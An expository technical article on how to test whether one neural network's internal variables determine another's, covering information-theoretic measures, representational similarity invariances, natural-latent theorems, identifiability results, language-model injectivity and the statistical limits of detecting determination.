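# Testing whether two neural networks' internal variables are functions of each other

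## What it means for one network's variables to be a function of another's

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, which are the network's internal variables. When two networks process the same input, network 2's variables are a function of network 1's if one could in principle work out network 2's activations from network 1's alone. Much of the work on comparing networks measures something looser, such as whether both networks place the same inputs close together, and it takes some care to tell what a high score on such a measure implies about whether one network's variables are a function of the other's.

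Whether one network's variables are a function of another's matters in practice because interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes from its internals, usually study one model at a time and want to know whether their findings hold in other models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used a linear map between activations to transfer interpretability tools across 110 ordered pairs of language models. How well the tools worked after transfer depended on the data the researchers used to fit the map. The question also bears on whether different networks learn the same concepts. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list among the field's core hypotheses universality, which is roughly the idea that different networks learn the same features. Wentworth and Lorell (2025),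 in *Natural Latents*, ask more generally when a wide variety of minds in one environment would converge on the same internal concept.

Three kinds of methods are relevant to this question. Information-theoretic tests estimate how much uncertainty about one network's variables remains once the other's are known. Geometric similarity measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and counts of shared nearest neighbours, compare how the two networks arrange the same inputs in space. Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other through a small trained map and measures how well the combined network performs.

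### Two activation matrices

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, which nearly all of these methods share. A researcher runs both networks on the same n inputs and chooses a layer in each. The chosen layer's activations for one input form a vector, the representation of that input. Stacking a network's n representations as rows gives an activation matrix with n rows and one column per internal variable. The two networks' matrices have the same number of rows but may differ in width, since one layer may have 512 variables and the other 4,096.

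Rows with the same number in the two matrices belong to the same input, but columns with the same number have no particular connection, because the order of neurons in a network is arbitrary. Any comparison therefore has to rely on the shared inputs.

Uncertainty requires probabilities, which come from the inputs. If we draw an input at random, its representations X in network 1 and Y in network 2 are random variables, even though both networks are deterministic.

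### Determination, first as functions and then in bits

Network 1's variables X determine network 2's variables Y if Y = f(X) for some function f, however nonlinear. Equivalently, any two inputs with the same representation in network 1 also have the same representation in network 2. Inputs with different representations in network 1 may still have the same representation in network 2.

If Y also determines X, a one-to-one function links the two. Claude Shannon built a small theory on this relation in 1953, and *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* (2024) sets it out with full proofs. Shannon defined the information in X as X itself, up to any reversible recoding, so two variables carry the same information exactly when each is a function of the other. One-way determination then partially orders variables. If X determines Y and Y determines Z, then X determines Z,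 but many pairs are unordered because neither variable determines the other.

Entropy puts numbers on this. For a variable with finitely many values,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values x and p(x) is the probability of each. H(X) is the average uncertainty about X in bits: 1 bit for a fair coin, 2 bits for four equally likely values. The conditional entropy

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X = x)

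is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once one knows X. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

X determines Y exactly when the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is 0. H(Y|X) is an average of terms that cannot be negative, so it is 0 only if every term is 0, which means that each value of X leaves only one possible value of Y. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself show which variable determines the other.

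These quantities can differ greatly from correlation. For example, suppose each network has a single internal variable, X in the first and Y in the second. X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and Y = X², so Y is 4, 1, 1 or 4 on the same inputs.

X has four equally likely values, so H(X) = 2 bits. Y has two, so H(Y) = 1 bit. X determines Y, so H(Y|X) = 0 and Y is a function of X. But Y does not determine the sign of X. If Y = 4, X is equally likely to be −2 or 2, and if Y = 1, X is equally likely to be −1 or 1. H(X|Y) is therefore 1 bit, and X is not a function of Y. The mutual information is H(X) − H(X|Y) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit, or equivalently H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

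The linear correlation between X and Y is 0. The mean of X is 0, so the covariance is the mean of X³, which is (−8 − 1 + 1 + 8)/4 = 0. The best straight-line prediction of Y from X is therefore the constant 2.5, whatever the value of X. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for the best-correlated linear combinations of two representations. Here each representation has only one column, so CCA also returns 0, as does the linear version of CKA. A researcher with only these tools would conclude that the networks have nothing in common, even though X determines Y.

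Suppose network 1 also has the variable |X|. This adds no information, since X already determines |X|, and H(Y|X) stays at 0. But Y = 3|X| − 2 on all four inputs, so a linear fit is now perfect, and the linear score rises from its minimum to its maximum. Linear measures therefore depend on the form in which network 1 holds the information as well as on the information.

Pairs of variables with equal mutual information can also be related in different ways. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) uses three independent fair bits A, B and C and sets X = (A, B) and Y = (A, C). I(X;Y) is 1 bit, as in the squaring example, but neither variable determines the other. The shared bit A can be computed from either variable alone, but each variable also has a private bit, so H(Y|X) and H(X|Y) are both 1 bit. Dividing the mutual information by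 the entropy of the variable to be recovered distinguishes the two examples. In the squaring example, I(X;Y)/H(Y) is 1 and I(X;Y)/H(X) is one half, while in the three-bit example both ratios are one half.

Exact determination is too strict for real measurements. Replacing it with the richest variable that X and Y can each compute exactly is a poor choice, because that variable is fragile. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* contains a construction that shows this. Let X have 1,024 equally likely values, and let Y equal X except that one time in a thousand it slips to the next value, with the last value wrapping round to the first. These slips reduce the information in the shared variable from 10 bits to none, because a chain of possible slips connects every value to every other, but they raise H(Y|X) only from 0 to about 0.011 bits. Wentworth and Lorell accordingly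 count one variable as approximately a function of another when the conditional entropy is small. It must be small relative to H(Y), because a variable that hardly varies has little entropy to begin with, so little uncertainty about it will remain whatever X is.

### Which differences count as no difference

Two activation matrices are almost never identical, so every similarity measure depends on a decision about which differences to ignore. A measure is called invariant to a class of maps if applying any map from that class to either representation leaves the score unchanged. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, the measure therefore cannot distinguish two representations related by such a map.

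Four classes matter most here. Each class in the table contains the ones above it, and the examples act on a representation with two columns, a and b.

| Class of map | Example | What always survives |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation with uniform scaling | (a, b) becomes (2b, −2a) | Angles, and ratios of distances between inputs |
| Invertible linear | (a, b) becomes (a, 100b) | Whatever a linear readout can recover |
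| Continuous invertible | (a, b) becomes (a, b³) | Continuity: an unbroken path stays unbroken |
| Any invertible | A lookup table without repeats replaces each pair of values | Only which inputs share a representation |

Linear CKA belongs to the top row and CCA to the second. Reflections count as rotations here, and both measures are also unaffected by a constant shift because they start by centring each column. Mutual information and mutual determination belong to the bottom row. Two representations that determine each other are the same under the widest class but may look unrelated under a narrower one.

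Researchers have disagreed about which class of maps is right. The case for invertible linear maps is that multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix, and the following weights by its inverse, leaves the network's output unchanged, so it seems odd to call the two versions different. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which brought CKA into this field, accepts that the output is unchanged but argues that such a change affects training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching one direction alters what a network learns. The paper also reports that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar high-variance directions, which suggests that the scale of a direction is meaningful. It therefore favours invariance only to rotation and uniform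 scaling. There is little room for compromise between the two positions, because a measure that is invariant to both rotation and the rescaling of single columns is invariant to every invertible linear map.

The answer can also depend on the representation. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings in which one axis runs from "bright" to "dark". Rotating these embeddings would destroy what makes them useful, so even the narrowest class in the table is too wide for them.

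Widening the class of maps reduces the risk of missing real determination, as in the squaring example, but increases the risk of finding it everywhere. Kornblith and colleagues prove that once a layer has at least as many variables as there are inputs, a measure invariant to invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score, because a linear map can then turn any of them into any other. Karakasis and Saad warn similarly that if a class of learned nonlinear maps is rich enough, the maps can produce agreement between two sets of measurements that share nothing.

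Invariance also leaves out direction. Sameness is symmetric, but X can determine Y without Y determining X. Some measures keep the direction, such as linear regression, which measures how much of the variance in Y a linear combination of the columns of X explains. The result can change when X and Y are swapped. Linear regression amounts to a test of determination in which f must be linear.

### Whole layers and single variables

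So far X and Y have stood for whole layers. A separate question is whether a single variable in one network has a counterpart in the other.

Let network 1 have two variables, a and b, each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let network 2 have the variables a + b and b − a. The layers determine each other, and the map between them is a rotation with uniform scaling, so they are identical by even the strictest measure in the table. But no single variable in one network matches a variable in the other. Knowing a leaves one bit of uncertainty about a + b. Knowing a + b leaves half a bit of uncertainty about a on average, because half the time the sum is 0 and both values of a are equally likely. The reverse happens in Karakasis and Saad's three-bit example, where A appears intact in both representations but neither representation determines the other.

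Measures that compare single variables must therefore be invariant to fewer transformations. Klabunde and colleagues list some, such as correlation matching, whose score stays the same when the columns are reordered but not when they are rotated. The distinction matters most to anyone who wants to apply an explanation of one neuron or feature to another network, because a good map between whole layers may be of little help to them.

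In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested whether success at translating whole representations brings success at matching concepts one to one, and vice versa. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of candidate concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. In theory, the two are equivalent if the autoencoders reconstruct the activations exactly and no two lists of concepts decode to the same activations. In practice, neither reliably produced the other.

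Some single neurons seem to have counterparts in other systems. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports that, across four image networks, three small language models and recordings from macaque cortex, units that responded more selectively, as if to only one concept, were more likely to have a match in another system. The effect was weaker in the language models. Selectivity is a proxy here, because nobody can observe the true underlying variables of natural images or text. A theory that predicts which variables two systems must share has to start with assumptions about those underlying variables.

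## Theorems on when one model's latent variables must determine another's

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations, such as the bias of a coin whose flips the model predicts. Two models can make the same predictions with quite different latent variables, so equal predictions alone do not show that either model's latents are a function of the other's. Wentworth and Lorell found conditions under which one model's latents must be a function of the other's. Other results, called identifiability theorems, are stronger but cover a narrower class of networks. If two such networks have exactly the same outputs, their final-layer representations are equal up to a linear map.

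### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell consider two probabilistic models that assign the same distribution to two observables, X₁ and X₂. The observables are parts of the data, such as the first and second halves of a document, not activations. The models may explain the data with different latents and may differ in any other way.

A latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent once one knows M. The conditional mutual information

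I(X₁;X₂|M) = H(X₁|M) − H(X₁|X₂,M)

is the number of bits that X₂ still provides about X₁ when M is already known. Mediation means that it is 0. For example, rolls of a die with an unknown bias depend on one another, because each roll is evidence about the bias, but they are independent given the bias.

A latent R is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that H(R|X₁) and H(R|X₂) are both 0. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which one can tell from any small patch of the bicycle in a photograph.

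A natural latent is a latent variable that both mediates and is redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated chunks are roughly independent given the temperature.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The main theorem is that if M mediates and R is redundant, then R is a function of M. For example, a document's language is redundant because a reader can identify it from either half. A latent that did not determine the language could not mediate between the halves by making them conditionally independent, because a French first half would still predict a French second half. Every mediator must therefore encode the language.

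Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but the chain rule for entropy is enough. Split the uncertainty about R, given M, into the part that X₁ removes and the part that remains:

H(R|M) = I(R;X₁|M) + H(R|X₁,M).

The second term is at most H(R|X₁), since extra knowledge cannot increase average uncertainty. For the first term, adding X₂ alongside R can only increase the information about X₁, so

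I(R;X₁|M) ≤ I(R,X₂;X₁|M) = I(X₁;X₂|M) + I(R;X₁|X₂,M).

The last term here is at most H(R|X₂), because nothing can remove more uncertainty about R than X₂ leaves. Together these give

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

If the conditions hold exactly, the right-hand side is 0 and M determines R. If they hold approximately, the remaining uncertainty about R is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

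No term on the right contains both R and M, so a researcher could get an upper bound on H(R|M) without directly comparing the two networks. They would measure how a variable R in network 1 relates to the data, and separately how network 2's variables M relate to the data. The bound is informative only if it is well below H(R).

If both models use natural latents, the theorem applies in each direction, so the latents determine each other. The theorem also implies that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator determines it.

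The converse also holds. If R mediates and is guaranteed to be a function of the other model's latent, whichever mediator that model uses, then R is natural. The other model could use X₁ itself, because X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known, so X₁ must determine R. The other model could equally use X₂, so X₂ must determine R too. R is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural. The converse would fail without the assumption that R mediates, since a constant is a function of every latent. It also requires the guarantee to cover every possible mediator. Two particular networks' latents may determine each other even if neither is natural, for example when the networks are identical copies.

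### A coin flipped 2,000 times

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. A coin has an unknown bias M, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, giving a first batch X₁, and then another 1,000 times, giving a second batch X₂. R is the median of the first batch, which indicates whether heads or tails came up more often in that batch.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is 0. The first batch determines R exactly. The second batch usually gives the same median, but it may not if the coin is nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips estimates the bias to within roughly 0.03 either way, so about 6% of coins fall in the doubtful range, and each of those leaves up to 1 bit of uncertainty. That suggests an error of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

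If a single limit has to cover both redundancy errors, this error counts twice, and the bound on H(R|M) is about 0.12 bits. The first batch contributes no error, so the inequality above tightens the bound to 0.058 bits. By a normal approximation, H(R|M) is actually about 0.041 bits, compared with an initial uncertainty of 1 bit about the median, so the bias almost determines the median.

The median does not determine the bias, because biases of 0.6 and 0.9 would both be expected to produce mostly heads. The median also does not mediate between the two batches, because among coins that came up mostly heads, the exact count in the first batch still helps to predict the count in the second.

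### Whether a trained network meets the assumptions

Redundancy is the easier condition to check in a network. One can split the input, for example into the two halves of a document, and measure how well each half alone predicts the variable.

Mediation is harder to satisfy in a useful way. An image classifier need not keep everything that two halves of a photograph have in common. If it discards the lighting, for example, the halves remain dependent given its activations. A wide layer, on the other hand, may give every input a different representation. It then mediates perfectly, but only because it determines the whole input, and therefore every other network's activations too. This is one reason determination is hard to test in deterministic networks.

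Models of sequences fit better. A recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time, carries in its hidden state everything it will use later. After it has read X₁, that state mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂ under the distribution of text that the network would generate. A transformer can use activations from earlier positions, so the mediator is all the activations at those positions. The activations of one layer at one position, which researchers more often compare, may leave a large mediation error.

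The theorem also assumes that the two models agree exactly on the distribution of the observables, and approximate agreement is not enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which X₁ and X₂ are each a million bits long. In the first model, X₂ is almost certainly a copy of X₁, with a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ that the two are independent. The second model swaps these probabilities. As a result, X₁, which holds a million bits, is very nearly a natural latent in the first model, while a constant, which holds no information, is very nearly one in the second.

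Yet the two distributions are only about 50 bits apart in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence in bits that a draw from one distribution gives for that distribution over the other. That is not much for language models, although several readers of the counterexample objected that the two models hold radically different views of the world, so their latents should be expected to differ. A divergence of 0.05 bits per token adds up to 50 bits over a 1,000-token document. An experimenter applying the theorem therefore needs to compare the models' distributions over whole observables, because a small average difference per token is weak evidence that those distributions are close.

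The same work offers a partial repair, which is to build each latent from fresh copies of the observables, each resampled given the other observable. In the counterexample, the implications of the two resampled latents for the data differ by only about 100 bits, although the latents themselves still differ by about a million bits.

### Latents that carry their own noise

Real data rarely have an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects the two conditions to older questions in information theory. In 1973 Gács and Körner asked how many bits one can compute with certainty from either observable alone. In 1975 Wyner asked how many bits a latent needs to explain all the dependence between them. Mutual information lies between these two quantities, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal. For a fair bit and a copy that flips 10%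 of the time, the Gács–Körner quantity is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's quantity is 0.873 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell have used two approximate versions of a natural latent, which both limit the mediation error but measure redundancy differently. A deterministic natural latent Λ has small H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), as in the theorem above. A stochastic one has small I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂), so once one observable is known, the other adds little information about Λ, though much about Λ may still be unknown.

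A reader's example in the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* shows how the two kinds of latent differ. Suppose a mirror fogs and a person gets goose pimples over the same range of temperatures. The exact temperature is a stochastic natural latent because it explains why the two signs occur together, and after seeing the mirror, looking at the skin gives no further information about the temperature. Neither sign determines the exact temperature. Whether the temperature is within the range is a deterministic natural latent, because either sign is enough to determine it.

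The difference matters for comparing networks because two stochastic natural latents need not be functions of each other. Each may contain random detail that the other lacks. However, the stochastic version is easier to look for in data, since it requires only three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

Even the stochastic errors cannot always be small together. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives an identity that holds for any latent and any distribution:

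I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

If Λ mediates exactly, the last term is 0, and the redundancy errors add up to the information Λ carries about the observables beyond what they share with each other. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the larger of the two redundancy errors is then at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.9, this minimum is 0.46 bits, while the variables share only 1.2 bits. The minimum rises towards half a bit as ρ approaches 1, and drops to 0 only when the variables are identical. Allowing some mediation error lowers the redundancy errors, but near ρ = 1 the best balance still leaves each of the three errors at about a fifth of a bit.

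This qualifies one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, in which the bias of a die is an approximate natural latent between two runs of 500 rolls. The second run doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate and adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. The error therefore does not vanish with more data, but it shrinks relative to the total information about the bias.

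### Turning a stochastic natural latent into a deterministic one

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors at most a modest multiple of the stochastic latent's. The exact case is easy to prove, since one can remove the noise and keep the part that both observables determine. The approximate case took much longer. They offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025 and announced their own that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

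Two researchers who sign themselves Alfred and Jeremy found that the proof was wrong after about 20 hours working through it, while trying to improve its bound. One step was supposed to increase the errors by only a small factor, but their counterexamples, strengthened with Lorell's help, showed that the increase could be unlimited. They still thought the conjecture was true. In numerical searches over pairs of binary variables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one, and searches over three-valued variables found no higher ratio.

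A proof in August 2026 showed that the conjecture is true. Lorell spent about a month developing it with language models, and the proof checker Lean verified it. For any two observables with finitely many values, and any latent, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most a fixed constant times the total stochastic error. The constant was 1,771 in the first version of the proof. Later work has lowered it to 96 and shown that it cannot be below 1.948.

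The difference between those constants matters in experiments. With a constant of 96, a total stochastic error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that some deterministic latent has a total error below 0.96 bits, which is useless if the latent holds 1 bit. With a constant near 2, the bound would be about 0.02 bits.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the latent is interesting. As Alfred and Jeremy point out, a constant always satisfies both redundancy conditions, and its mediation error is just I(X₁;X₂), which is small when the observables share little information. A copy of X₁ has no mediation error, and its only nonzero redundancy error is H(X₁|X₂). In many of their numerical cases, the best deterministic latent did hardly better than one of these trivial choices. Anyone who reports small errors for a candidate natural latent should therefore also report the errors of a constant and of a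 copy.

### Models with identical outputs

Identifiability theory starts from the outputs instead, and works out which internal changes leave them the same. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that compute the probability of an output y for an input x as

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Here f(x) is the final-layer representation of the input, and g(y) is a vector that the model has learned for each possible output, such as a class label or the next token. Language models like GPT-2 have this form, and so do standard classifiers.

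Suppose two such models, with functions f, g and f′, g′ and representations of the same dimension d, give the same probabilities for every input. Pick one output y₀ as a reference. The denominator cancels from the difference of two log-probabilities, which leaves

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left-hand side is the same for both models, so the right-hand side is too. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the first model's difference vectors for d further outputs, and let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input x. If L is invertible, f(x) = Af′(x) for a fixed matrix A.

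The theorem assumes that the representations do not all lie in a smaller subspace, and that the output vectors do not either. This diversity condition makes both L and A invertible. It is plausible for GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and representations with roughly a thousand dimensions. It fails for a classifier with 10 classes and 512-dimensional representations, because the 10 output vectors span at most 9 dimensions after the reference vector is subtracted.

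When the theorem's conditions hold, the two models' final layers determine each other through a linear map, and CCA and linear regression are suitable ways to look for it. A linear CKA score below 1 would not contradict the theorem, because the map need not be a rotation.

### Models with nearly identical outputs

Independently trained models never have exactly the same outputs. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' representations can be far from linear transformations of each other even when the KL divergence between their outputs is small.

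Their construction places the inputs of each class in a cluster that points towards the class's output vector. A second model has the same clusters in a different order, so classes that are neighbours in the first model are far apart in the second. When the output vectors are long, both models put nearly all the probability on the correct class. They differ only in how they rank the classes to which both assign very low probability, and KL divergence gives those classes almost no weight. In a simulation, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the representations stayed at 0.001 or below.

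Although linear comparison fails on this construction, a nonlinear function can still compute either representation from the other if the second model moves each cluster as a rigid block and the clusters do not overlap. As in the squaring example, a canonical correlation near 0 would then rule out a linear map but not determination.

Something similar can happen in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, with a final representation of only two dimensions. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and their average canonical correlation was 0.55. This is good evidence that equal performance does not imply linearly similar representations, but weaker evidence about models with nearly identical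 outputs, because the divergence between the runs was about 1.1, almost as large as the losses. Two dimensions also leave very little room to arrange 10 classes.

A different measure of distance between outputs, defined by Nielsen and colleagues, does give a guarantee. It compares how log-probabilities vary across inputs and across outputs, so unlikely outputs count as well as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of representational dissimilarity is at most 2dε, where d is the dimension of the representation. The dissimilarity measure is informative only below 1, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is less than 1/(2d), or 0.0005 for a representation with 1,000 dimensions. The two CIFAR-10 runs were about 1.55 apart, too far for the guarantee to be useful. In small synthetic tasks, wider networks learned closer output distributions and more similar representations, and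 the two quantities moved together even where the guarantee did not apply. This is a reason to compare full log-probabilities, including those of unlikely outputs, before treating two models as equivalent.

### What training selects

Dissimilar solutions may exist without training finding them. Ziyin and Chuang study embedded deep linear networks, a simple case in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. They prove that if two such networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent, every layer of one learns the same representation as every layer of the other, up to a rotation. This holds even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data. Most solutions that minimise the loss lack this property, so the agreement comes from the training method, not the task. The proof also suggests at least six ways the agreement can fail.

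Another recent theorem concerns LeJEPA, a method that trains a network to give related views of the same input similar representations, while a second loss term keeps the representations from collapsing to a constant. If independent Gaussian latents generated the data through an unknown nonlinear process, the unique optimum of LeJEPA recovers those latents up to a rotation. The representations of two networks that both reached the optimum would therefore determine each other, and their similarity would be 1 even under a measure as strict as linear CKA. A lower score could mean that training stopped short of the optimum or that the data did not come from independent Gaussian latents.

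Most comparisons of trained networks involve intermediate layers, where these results are less useful. Ziyin and Chuang's theorem covers every layer, but only in linear networks. Nielsen and colleagues note that identifiability is still an open problem for the intermediate layers of nonlinear networks.

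## Why determination is hard to test in deterministic networks

For the intermediate layers of ordinary networks, a researcher has to look for determination in recorded activations. Two problems arise even before the researcher decides how to estimate entropy. First, one variable can determine another for reasons unrelated to what either network learned. Second, when determination seems to fail, the data are usually still compatible with some very complicated function that the researcher has missed.

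### Determination whatever the networks learned

If a layer of network 1 gives every input a different representation, its activations determine every other network's activations on the same input. The function f from network 1's activations X to network 2's activations Y finds the input that produced X, then runs network 2 on it. The argument doesn't depend on training, so network 2 could have random weights.

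The same thing happens in any finite dataset without repeated representations. If 10,000 images are equally likely and no two share a representation in either network, then H(X), H(Y) and I(X;Y) are all log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, so every pair of layers gets the same score.

For similar reasons, Kornblith and colleagues dismissed mutual information as a way to compare representations. They noted that when two representations are deterministic functions of the same input, the mutual information between them cannot exceed the mutual information between either one and the input. In a fully invertible network, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input. The upper limit is mainly a problem when every score reaches it, since lower scores could still be informative. Fully invertible networks are a special design, so how widely the objection applies depends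 on how often ordinary networks also preserve their inputs.

### Infinite or constant mutual information

This problem had already come up in a dispute about training. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) estimated how much information each layer of a small network carried about its input during training. It divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal intervals and counted how the outputs for the network's 4,096 equally likely inputs fell into them. The estimates declined over much of training, apparently because the network was compressing its input.

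Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the true value could not have declined. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, a layer gives different inputs different representations for almost every choice of weights, so the mutual information always equals the entropy of the input, here 12 bits. When they repeated the measurement with narrower intervals, the curves rose to that constant. The decline came from the rounding, because the representations of inputs of the same class had moved closer together until they shared intervals.

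If the input is continuous, the mutual information is infinite. For example, let X be uniform between 0 and 1 and let Y = X. If we cut both ranges into 2ᵏ equal cells, the cell of X determines the cell of Y, which gives k bits of information, and k can be arbitrarily large. Mutual information is defined as the least upper bound of the information between cells over all ways of cutting the ranges, so here it is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses this definition to prove that the mutual information between a deep network's continuous input and its output is infinite.

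Even infinite mutual information does not establish determination. In the earlier example, X = (A, B) and Y = (A, C). If A, B and C are independent continuous variables instead of bits, the shared variable A alone makes I(X;Y) infinite, although neither X nor Y determines the other.

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that some activation functions behave differently. A ReLU unit outputs 0 for every negative input, so a ReLU layer can give two inputs the same representation, and determination is no longer automatic. But two inputs share a representation only if they produce the same value at every unit that is active for either of them, which is unlikely for two different photographs and a wide layer.

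### Language models preserve the whole prompt

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard transformer language model is almost surely injective, meaning that it gives different prompts different final representations at the last token.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their representations as a function of the network's weights. If the activation functions are smooth, this distance is a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either 0 everywhere or 0 only on a set of measure zero, and random initial weights fall in such a set with probability zero. The first case is ruled out by a single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different representations, which is easy to construct. The representations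 also remain different during training, because a gradient descent step cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and one can deliberately break injectivity, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched real models for collisions, which are pairs of prompts with the same representation. They counted two representations as the same if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. Models with weights rounded to four or eight bits produced no collisions either.

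They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from one layer's activations at all positions. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded activations. In a test on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

SIPIT makes it possible to run the two-step function f on two language models, by recovering the prompt from network 1 and then feeding it to network 2. Because injectivity holds at initialisation as well as after training, an untrained model's activations determine a trained model's. Kornblith and colleagues' objection therefore applies to ordinary language models as well as to networks designed to be invertible. Plain determination between whole layers provides no evidence about shared learning in these models, because f contains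 a complete copy of network 2.

### Shuffled strips

Data can refute determination outright only if they include two inputs that produce the same value of the variable in network 1 but different values of the variable in network 2. Without such a pair, a researcher can only look at the overall pattern of the data, and an old result in statistics shows that this pattern can rule out little.

Kimeldorf and Sampson proved in 1978 that two variables can be one-to-one functions of each other and still be arbitrarily close to independent. In *Some Applications of Monotone Transformations in Statistics*, Sampson (1993) adds that a random sample from such a pair would be practically indistinguishable from a sample from independent variables.

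Two variables can determine each other exactly and still be nearly indistinguishable from independent ones. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is X with its first three decimal digits swapped with the next three, so that X = 0.123456… gives Y = 0.456123…. This cuts the unit interval into a million strips and rearranges them. Swapping the digits again recovers X. But the first three digits of X are independent of the first three digits of Y, and the correlation between X and Y is only about 0.002. A scatter plot of 1,000 points would look like random dots. Swapping longer blocks of digits brings X and Y even closer to independence.

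*On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient* (Bücher and Dette, 2024) explains that shuffled strips can approximate any joint distribution of two continuous variables, including those in which the variables are dependent. A noisy cloud of points with a correlation of 0.5 may therefore come from a noisy relation or from an exact function with very many pieces.

Bücher and Dette work out what this means for Chatterjee's coefficient, a score that is 0 exactly when X and Y are independent and 1 exactly when X determines Y. Suppose a test wrongly reports dependence in 5% of independent samples, and its statistic varies continuously with the data. Then for any sample size, there are pairs with a true score of 1 whose dependence the test detects with a probability at most slightly above 5%. Confidence intervals have a similar problem. If a 95% interval is valid for all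 continuous distributions and its ends vary continuously with the data, it must cover everything from the true score up to 1 at least 90% of the time. Such an interval can give a lower bound on the score, but it can rarely rule out that X determines Y.

A test that can fail must therefore limit how rough f may be. In the digit example, moving X from 0.123999 to 0.124000 moves Y from 0.999123 to 0.000124. If f may stretch distances by at most a factor of 10, any two points 0.001 apart in X must be within 0.01 in Y, and a sample of 1,000 points would contain hundreds of violations. More generally, *On continuity of Chatterjee's rank correlation and related dependence measures* (Ansari and Fuchs, 2025) proves that Chatterjee's coefficient no longer jumps between nearly identical distributions if small changes in X can only change the distribution of Y by a limited amount, with the same limit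 along the whole sequence of approximating pairs. Kimeldorf and Sampson's remedy was to allow only functions that always rise or always fall, which is too narrow for networks because it would exclude even Y = X².

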